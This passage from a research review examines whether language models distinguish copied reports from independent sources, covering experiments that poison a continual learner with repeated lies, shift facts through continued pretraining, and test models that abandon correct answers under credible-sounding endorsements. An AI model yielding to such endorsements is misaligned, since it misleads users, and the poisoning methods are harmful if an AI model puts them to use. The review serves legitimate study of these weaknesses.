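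Instructing the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original ranking of sources. Finetuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not the prompt repeated a table, and also instructed it to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government source and a table with no named source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

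Newer models also respond to how well supported a claim appears. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 as well as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers took exam questions that the models had answered correctly and added a statement endorsing a plausible wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer far more often when the statement came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. They also switched more often when the source was said to have a better record of accuracy.

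The credible sources included several independent sources that agreed, a single expert, and an authoritative reference. But the prompt stated that those that agreed were independent, which can be false, so the models did not have to work this out from the reports. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models are sensitive to some forms of dependence between sources. It also reports that models weigh a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing in the conversation confirms that source.

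### Training on copies

Metales and colleagues also tested what happens when a model trains on repeated reports. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B as a *continual learner*, a model that keeps updating its parameters as new text arrives. They trained it on simulated news containing 400 true facts about invented people, 100 genuine updates to facts the model knew, and 171 lies. Each lie appeared in one original report and ten exact copies.

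The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every report, and 83% when it trained on only the first report of each claim. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.1), so ten further copies had no clear effect.

The program also replayed claims it had already accepted, so this doesn't mean that the model learned as much from one exposure as from eleven. For every 16 new reports, the program added 32 claims from a buffer of up to 512 and trained for eight steps of 16 examples each. That is 128 examples drawn from 48 items, so an average item came up more than twice per round. If the program drew at random from a full buffer, a stored claim would also return about once every 16 rounds. A claim accepted once could therefore receive many exposures, and the comparison is between many exposures and somewhat more. Metales and colleagues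 do not discuss this.

An earlier experiment in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) gives some idea of how much replay might matter. It used the same small model and a similar stream, in which each claim appeared twice. Without replay, the model learned 19% of the new facts, compared with about 6% for guessing. A version with replay learned 80%, but it also concentrated on surprising claims and averaged its parameters over time, so replay may not account for the whole gain.

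The test may also have missed differences in how strongly the model preferred a lie, because it counted a lie as absorbed if it was the model's first choice among 12 to 18 possible values, by any margin. The training statements, such as the one about Ta Tasken's birthplace, named no outlet, so the model had no way to learn where a claim came from. The experiment therefore can't show whether a second source would have affected the model more than a second copy.

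Copies had a much larger effect when another model decided what the learner should train on. With phi4 in this role, the learner absorbed 83% of the lies about invented people when phi4 saw all the reports so far, and 51% when phi4 saw only one report from each detected group of copies. In a later run, the researchers inserted the claims into real news articles and added their test for new names and numbers. Absorption fell from 82% to 16%. This drop is partly due to the choice of articles, because the same text-matching software had been used to find the groups of copies. A model's response to repetition in a prompt can thus affect another model's parameters.

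Counting sources without a judge was less reliable. One rule accepted a claim after reports from two apparently separate groups. The software recognised 92% of exact copies, so the probability that it would miss at least one of ten was

$$1-0.92^{10}\approx 0.57$$

The rule accepted 57% of the copied lies, because a single undetected copy counted as a second source. It also accepted every lie that two sources had agreed to tell, since neither had copied the other.

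*Continued pretraining* is a more direct test of repetition, because it resumes ordinary training on new documents. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, resumed the training of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 facts, paired each with a plausible falsehood (the fastest animal is the tiger instead of the cheetah), and wrote both versions in the styles of news, encyclopaedias, forums, social media and academic papers. The length of training stayed the same while the share of documents giving the false version changed:

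| Documents with the false version | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

When half the documents were false, a model that reproduced their frequencies would have given the false answer half the time. The models gave it less often, perhaps because they had learned the true facts earlier. Typically, 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version or expressed no clear preference.

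Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. In the experiments that put a contradiction in the prompt, frequent facts were more resistant. That resistance need not carry over to training, where a false statement changes the parameters that hold the fact. However, the study used only 52 facts, and heavy training on them also damaged the models. After about 1,000 steps, models asked to justify their false answers often produced fragments or repetitive loops.

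The experiment shows that the balance of claims in later training can override earlier knowledge, however many sources originally supported it. It doesn't separate the effect of adding false statements from that of removing true ones, because each change in the mixture did both. As Metales and colleagues point out, it also doesn't compare copies with independent sources.

### Sources a model learns to trust

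Some training experiments vary the source of a claim while holding its exposure count fixed, but they concern the reliability of sources rather than their number. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) finetuned LLaMA2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, and the model read each set in five wordings. The model gave details in newspaper style a higher probability in 64% of tests when the conflicting set was in the style of a novel, and in 61% when it was in the style of social media posts. The kind of document a claim appears in can therefore affect the probability a model gives it, even when exposure count and the number of wordings are equal.

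Li and colleagues suspected that models may learn to prefer newspaper style because newspapers agree with the rest of the training data more often than novels do. To test this, they invented newspapers, named them in opening phrases such as "According to…", and divided them into two sets, A and B.

In the training data, each person had two biographies with conflicting details, one citing a newspaper from set A and the other a newspaper from set B. Some people also had biographies that cited no source, each agreeing with one of the first two, for example nine with A and one with B. If the model also favoured A's details for people who had only the two conflicting biographies, it must have learned something about the newspapers.

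The preference was close to 50% when the additional biographies were evenly divided, and it rose as they became more one-sided. The effect also appeared when every biography cited the same newspaper and the sets differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000. In another version, the researchers added nine biographies that agreed with the novels for every one that agreed with the newspapers, which reversed the model's original preference for newspaper style.

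These are real traces of agreement between documents, stored in the parameters, but copying produces agreement just as well as independent reporting does. The supporting biographies name no source, and nine of them could derive from one person. Judged by agreement, an agency whose stories 1,000 sites reprint would look very trustworthy, and a reporter who alone uncovered a fact would look unreliable.

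The position of a source's name may matter too. When Li and colleagues moved it to the end of each biography, the model's activations no longer separated the two sets of newspapers. A source named at the end can't influence the model's predictions of the details above it. An agency credit would have the same problem at the foot of a reprint, but not in the opening line.

Slocum and colleagues cited another experiment, which marked sources with tags instead of newspaper names. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) finetuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages. They gave famous people random strings as aliases and wrote short definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a name. The tags were also random strings, so they initially had no meaning.

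In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases together with questions and answers about them. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, which were all correct whichever tag they carried. It then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag.

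The model learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, with nearly the same training loss, but it made more use of one kind when answering questions. This difference in use was small but consistent across 20 runs. It grew when the tags were a better guide to reliability, and it became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the tags may have come to mean something like "the following is true" and "the following is false".

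One result complicates this reading. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with definitions under a new tag than with those under the reliable one. They could not explain this. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag. When the researchers combined the data from both stages into one, the reliable tag came out ahead.

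In principle, a model might learn in the same way to discount text that shows signs of copying, but nothing in these experiments would teach it to. The reliable tag became useful because the definitions marked with it helped the model predict answers in other documents. An accurate agency story also helps with such predictions, however many pages reprint it, so a model that learned to give more weight to the agency's stories might learn more from each reprint rather than discount it.

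### The comparison that is missing

A limited search of recent preprints found no training experiment that varies how many independent sources state a fact while keeping the number of exposures fixed. Among the closest experiments, one by O'Neill and colleagues compared repeated statements with varied examples, all written by one language model.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to produce the address of a web page in response to a search query. In one comparison, each page had 16 training examples, either two queries repeated eight times each or 16 different queries. Using 16 different queries raised accuracy from 6.8% to 14.0% on new queries unlike any the model had trained on for that page. The comparison varied only the queries, not the sources of what the page said.

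Independent sources would be harder to vary than wordings, because they sometimes disagree. Suppose that reporters name the correct one of two towns 80% of the time, and that both towns are equally likely beforehand. Ten independent reports might divide eight to two. Each report multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of the town it names, so the majority's town has odds of $4^{8-2}$, or 4,096 to 1. Ten copies of one report agree perfectly but leave the odds at 4 to 1. A perfect predictor of the next word would rank the two cases the other way round:

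| Reports | Ideal reasoner's confidence | Share of reports naming the town |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent, divided eight to two | 99.98% | 80% |
| Ten copies of one report | 80% | 100% |

The last column is also the probability that a perfect predictor would assign to the town's name. A model trained on such data could therefore be more confident of the copied claim just because no training document contradicted it.

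To avoid this, researchers could compare only facts on which all ten reports agree. Ten independent reporters would all name the correct town only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), so the researchers would have to generate many more facts than they used. The copied and independent reports would also need equally varied wording, and they would still have to include signs of where their information came from, such as bylines or agency credits near the beginning. If the model was then more confident about the independently reported facts, or less likely to abandon them when a prompt contradicted them, that would show that source independence had affected what it learned.

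A second version could reward the model for learning the difference. The training data would include an official register entry giving the correct town for some of the facts. Ten unanimous independent reports would match the register almost every time, but ten copies of one report would match it only 80% of the time, so a model that could tell the two apart would predict the register better. The researchers could then test the model on facts with no register entry in the training data. If the model had still learned nothing about independence, ordinary pretraining would be even less likely to teach it, since most facts on the web have no official register.

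## Whether models can use or report how well a fact is supported

Most signs of how well a fact is supported are useful only to a researcher who has a probe or can search a corpus. The clearest evidence that models can use this information themselves comes from questions that don't mention support, such as which of two countries is larger.

### Choosing the name seen more often

France appears about 211 million times in OLMo-2's training corpus and Brazil about 67 million times, although Brazil covers 15 times the area. A model that goes by frequency will say that France is larger. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, put questions like this to models at many points in training, always naming the two entities in both orders. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which entity the model would pick:

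$$P(\text{picks } e_1)=\sigma\left(w_f\log\frac{\text{count}_t(e_1)}{\text{count}_t(e_2)}+w_v\log\frac{v(e_1)}{v(e_2)}+b\right)$$

Here $\text{count}_t(e)$ is how often the name had appeared in training by step $t$, and $v(e)$ is the true value, such as a country's area. The constant $b$ captures a tendency to pick the entity that comes first or last in the question. Because of the logarithm, only the ratio of the counts matters, so 3,000 mentions against 1,000 has the same effect as 3 million against 1 million. If $e_1$ is France and $e_2$ is Brazil, the log ratio of the counts is 1.1 and the log ratio of the areas is −2.7, so a positive $w_f$ favours France and a positive $w_v$ favours Brazil. To find the model's main strategy at each point, the researchers removed each term in turn and checked which removal worsened the regression's predictions most.

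They first trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with up to 1% comparison sentences. The models relied mainly on frequency at first. This reliance peaked around step 200 and faded by step 1,000 in every mixture. Next, the models relied on position, though those trained on 1% comparison sentences skipped this phase. The true values mattered only in models whose data contained at least 0.1% comparison sentences.

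When the researchers selected text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. This is evidence that the distribution of names causes the phase, although selecting text this way also changes its topics.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Chan and colleagues tested nine comparisons, each in two variants, one asking for the larger entity and the other for the smaller. The largest model relied mainly on frequency in 15 of the 18 variants at its earliest public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens. By the end of the main pretraining stage, the two larger models had learned to compare countries by their true areas, but the two smaller ones had not.

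Frequency thus affects the model's answers, but the early model probably doesn't use it as evidence of size. In eight of the nine variants that asked for the *smaller* entity, it still tended to pick the more frequent one, which is usually wrong. A model that has learned little beyond which words are common would do the same. Chan and colleagues leave open whether models internally represent an entity's frequency.

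Finished models seem to use a more sensible version of this cue. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare pairs of rivers, buildings, cities and other entities on a numerical value. They balanced the questions so that popularity was independent of name order, word associations and whether the model's own estimates of the two values gave the right answer. The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the entity with the larger value was also more popular.

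Half the prompts asked for the smaller value, so naming the more popular entity every time would have helped on one half and hurt on the other. The result therefore suggests that models associate popularity with size. The order of the names had a stronger effect than popularity, and reasoning before answering made the models rely more on their numerical estimates. Lehmann and colleagues measured popularity by page views, so this is evidence about popularity more than about how often the models saw an entity in training.

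Both studies also concern names, not facts, and a preference for common names would produce guesses like "London" for an unfamiliar chemist.

### Tracing stated confidence to training text

A model could also reflect how well a fact is supported by saying how sure it is. Ni and colleagues found some sign of this when they reversed their questions about celebrities' parents to ask for the parents' children. The reversed questions were presumably less familiar, and ChatGPT called its answer uncertain for 56% of them, compared with 23% of the original questions. However, its stated confidence fell by less than its accuracy, and it was confidently wrong on 31% of the reversed questions.

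Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training text behind such statements. With their method, TracVC, they ask a model a question and then ask for the probability that its answer is correct. A keyword search retrieves ten training documents that resemble the question and answer, and ten that resemble the request for a probability and the model's reply. Each document $d$ then gets an influence score:

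$$\psi(d)=\frac{\nabla\ell(d)\cdot\nabla\ell(q,a,p,c)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(d)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(q,a,p,c)\rVert}$$

The letters $q$, $a$, $p$ and $c$ stand for the question, the answer, the request for a probability and the stated confidence. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ of a text determines how training on it would adjust the model's input embeddings. A score near 1 means training on $d$ would change the embeddings in almost the same direction as training on the whole exchange.

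Each question allows 100 comparisons between a document on its topic and a document about confidence. Xia and colleagues divided the number of comparisons that the topic documents won by the number they lost. A ratio above 1 is meant to show that the model's confidence rests on text about the question, and a ratio below 1 that it rests on text that merely sounds confident. They tested 11 versions of four models on almost 5,000 questions, with these results for the finished OLMo models:

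| Model | Ratio | Comparisons won by topic documents |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |

The results are mixed. Xia and colleagues suggest that the 13-billion-parameter model may have learned how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They also suspect that larger models pick up more superficial patterns, but only one comparison between two sizes of the same model supports this. In the 13-billion-parameter model, topic documents had relatively more influence when the answer was correct, but the smaller OLMo models did not show this pattern.

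The method may not isolate the stated confidence. When the researchers left $c$ out of the calculation, the ratios hardly changed (1.17, 1.41 and 0.75). They took this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the scores reflect the question, answer and request much more than the number the model gave. In that case, the method would trace a confidence of 0.9 and one of 0.3 to much the same documents.

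Shared vocabulary could also inflate the scores, because a token's input embedding affects the loss on a text only if the text contains that token. The researchers searched for pretraining documents in Dolma even for the OLMo-2 models, which were trained on a different corpus.

Even a sound result from TracVC wouldn't show whether a model is more confident about facts that appear more often in its training data, let alone about facts that have more sources. A document can resemble a question about Tolvay's birthplace without stating where she was born, and TracVC doesn't count how many documents give the answer.

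### Asking models how popular something is

The most direct test would be to ask a model how often a fact appeared in its training data, or in how many sources, and compare its answer with the corpus. A limited search found no study that does either. The closest, *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026), has models judge popularity instead. It used two OLMo-3 models and counted names in their 7.4 trillion tokens of training data. It sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types, such as people and products, and kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent of each.

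The models judged popularity in two ways. They gave each entity a score from 0 to 1,000, and in a separate test they picked the more popular of two entities. The researchers converted these choices into a ranking, much as a chess federation ranks players from the results of their games. The table gives rank correlations with the counts, averaged over the five types:

| Entities | Wikipedia page views | 7B model, scores | 7B model, pairs | 32B model, scores | 32B model, pairs |
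|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Rarest | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Most frequent | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The correlations in the first row look impressive, but leaving out the middle of the range inflates them. Suppose a judge could tell the 200 rare entities from the 200 frequent ones and ordered each group at random. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the average rank would be 0.25 in one group and 0.75 in the other. The correlation would then be the share of the variance in ranks that lies between the groups:

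$$\rho=\frac{1/16}{1/12}=0.75$$

Every figure in the first row is near or below this value. The other two rows are better evidence that the models' judgments vary with the amount of exposure, and the relationship in those rows is weak to moderate.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow page views. Their table doesn't establish this, because it compares exposure with the judgments and with page views, but doesn't compare the judgments with page views. The strongest sign that the models track something beyond public fame is in the second row, which covers rare entities. Page views there were almost unrelated to the counts, while the models' choices between pairs still had a correlation of about 0.3 with them. But page views for obscure topics are noisy, and a name can itself suggest how common it is. For example, "Springfield Public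 Library" probably occurs more often than the name of a minor asteroid, and a person could guess this from the names alone.

### Fame as a substitute for exposure

A model could thus estimate its exposure to a subject well without any access to that exposure. If it knows that Paris is a capital with millions of inhabitants, it can infer that many documents mention Paris, as can a person who has never seen the training data. It could similarly estimate its exposure to Tolvay from how much people usually write about chemists.

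In finished models, an entity's fame is hard to separate from the model's familiarity with it. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.70 between an entity's page views and the probability that 22 models assigned to its name. Public measures can also be very poor proxies for exposure. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), the number of times an entity appears in Wikidata, a public database of facts, had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with its count in Dolma.

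Studies of other kinds of self-report raise similar doubts. A model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of words is. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged the temperature behind their own sentences no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same sentences. They seemed to rely on what high-temperature text generally looks like. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that in the tests it examined, a linear probe on the input embeddings did as well as the model's own reports. Those embeddings come before any of the model's processing, so such reports need not draw on its internal states.

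The usual way to test whether a model has special access to information about itself is to compare it with a second model given the same outside information. Researchers could finetune two models on examples of how often various facts appeared in the *first* model's training data, then have both estimate the frequency of other facts in that data. If the second model did just as well, the first model's estimates would not be evidence of special access to its own training history. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a similar test on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

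This control can miss real self-knowledge if the two models are too similar. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on another model's activations did about as well as probes on its own in most cases, but the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On questions where only one model was right, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. A model's activations therefore contain a little information about its factual recall that another model's activations lack. However, the experiment measured correctness rather than exposure to facts in training, and a separate probe, not the model itself, read the information from the activations.

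The equivalent for exposure is to select facts that appear often in one model's training data and seldom in the other's. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) does this with 747 sentences from six novels, using OLMo-2 and Pythia models whose corpora contain different numbers of copies of them. If exposure leaves a trace, each sentence should be easier to predict for the model whose corpus contains more copies of it. A sentence's fame and writing quality are the same for both models, so their effects mostly cancel when one model's loss is subtracted from the other's.

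The difference in loss followed the difference in copies only very weakly. Among sentences from the same book, the rank correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters, so exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. For the 13-billion-parameter pair it was −0.07 and not statistically significant. Lines were clearly easier to predict only when they had roughly a thousand copies or more, such as the opening of a famous novel, and those lines were common in both corpora.

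The same design could test self-reports. Researchers could ask both models how often each sentence appeared in their training data, then check whether the difference between the estimates follows the difference between the actual counts. Estimates based on a sentence's fame would be about the same for both models, so they would mostly cancel out in the subtraction. Nik Khah's result suggests that this test may find little effect for verbatim sentences, at least in models of this size. But a fact can appear in many wordings, so it could leave a stronger trace than any one sentence.

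Inserting new material into training rules out fame as an explanation. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes such an experiment with OLMo 2, using 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model. The model trained once on one document from each pair. Its predictions improved more for that document than for the other in 85% of pairs, by an average of 0.022 in log probability per token, or about 2% in probability. A single exposure thus leaves a small trace that fame can't explain, but the experiment did not test whether the model could report it.

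A direct test of self-reports could insert each of several invented facts into the training data 1, 10 or 100 times, chosen at random, and ask the model to estimate how often each appeared. The model could succeed without anything like a counter if it judged by how easily it recalls each fact, since that ease is an effect of exposure rather than a guess about the world. It might need some finetuning first, as did the Llama model that learned to report in which training stage it had seen an alias.

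### The same answer with different evidence behind it

A probability alone can't show how much evidence supports a belief. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish a belief's *content*, which is what it predicts now, from its *weight*, which is how many new observations the prediction is worth. Their example is a coin with an unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts out considering every bias equally likely, and then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, gives the next toss a probability of heads of

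$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

After one head in two tosses, the predicted chance of heads is 2/4, and after twenty heads in forty it is 21/42, so both predictions are 50%. The difference in how much evidence supports them shows only when new evidence arrives. One more head raises the first prediction to 60% but the second only to 51%.

To measure it in a model, Li and colleagues put a record of past tosses in the prompt, added $m$ new ones and noted the resulting prediction. They repeated this with different shares of heads in the old tosses ($\pi$) and in the new ones ($\kappa$), and fitted

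$$p_{\text{post}}=c+a\pi+S\kappa,\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The slope $a$ is the influence of the old evidence, and $S$ is the influence of the new. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a$ is 64/82 and $S$ is 16/82 (the formula for $p$ adds 2 to the 80 tosses). The ratio $a/S$ is 4, so $w$ is 16 × 4 = 64, the true number of old tosses.

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters. They gave the same 64 tosses either as a list of outcomes or as a summary, such as "48 heads and 16 tails". An ideal observer would treat the two alike, but the models did not:

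| Form of the evidence | What 64 tosses were worth |
|---|---|
| Listed one by one | 20 to 53 |
| Summarised as counts | 9 to 151 |
| Either form, after reasoning that writes out the counts (three models) | 58 to 67 |

The largest models were no closer than the smallest to giving a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 64 tosses. The weight also depended on how the question was worded. One of the largest models treated the summary as equivalent to 9 tosses when asked how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads, and to 25 when asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads. The amount of evidence was the same, so it can't explain these differences.

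Li and colleagues propose that the models work out the weight of the evidence behind a belief each time from the text in the prompt, rather than keeping a count of it. The last row of the table fits this explanation. Once a model had written down the old counts and added the new ones, its answer followed the written total, even when it had miscounted.

In another test, the researchers stopped later parts of Llama-3.1-8B's processing from drawing on the first 48 of the 64 listed tosses. Although the model had already processed these tosses, the belief kept only about 30% of its weight. They also tried to add weight directly by shifting the activations for a short record toward those for a long one, but this didn't make the belief any firmer.

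A belief with no text behind it can be easy to overturn. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models so that they answered as if they had seen a different record of tosses. Sixteen new tosses nearly erased this artificial belief in one model and removed at least three quarters of it in the other, while natural beliefs kept over 40% of their content. An unrelated passage of the same length left the artificial beliefs in place, so the loss came from the new evidence. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the artificial belief persisted about as well as a natural one.

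### From coin tosses to trained facts

Li and colleagues tested only beliefs set up through the prompt or the activations, so whether their findings apply to facts learned in training can only be inferred. When someone asks where Tolvay was born, the prompt contains no obituaries for the model to re-read. If models can judge the weight of evidence only from text in the prompt, they could recall a trained fact but not how much evidence supported it. A model would then have no way to judge whether to accept a correction to the Velm bridge's closing date more readily than one to Tolvay's birthplace.

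Trained facts may still act as if they had some evidence behind them. The parameters influence every answer, whereas the artificial beliefs came from changing the activations for one prompt. Some models resist contradiction more when a fact is more frequent in the training data, which suggests that a well-learned fact can act like a belief with more evidence. But copies of one report could strengthen this resistance as much as independent reports.

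Reasoning may also help less here than it did with the coin. The models could write out the number of tosses because the prompt contained the tosses. A model reasoning about Tolvay would first have to estimate how many reports its training data contained. If it based that estimate on her fame, the number would look like evidence but add none.

To start to settle this, Li and colleagues suggest finetuning two models until they make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble observations and the other directly on the target probability, and then comparing how quickly contrary evidence changes each model's prediction. The coin experiments can't show whether models give a repeated observation too much weight, because every toss is a separate observation. Adding a third model trained on copies of a few of the observations would extend the proposed experiment to source independence.
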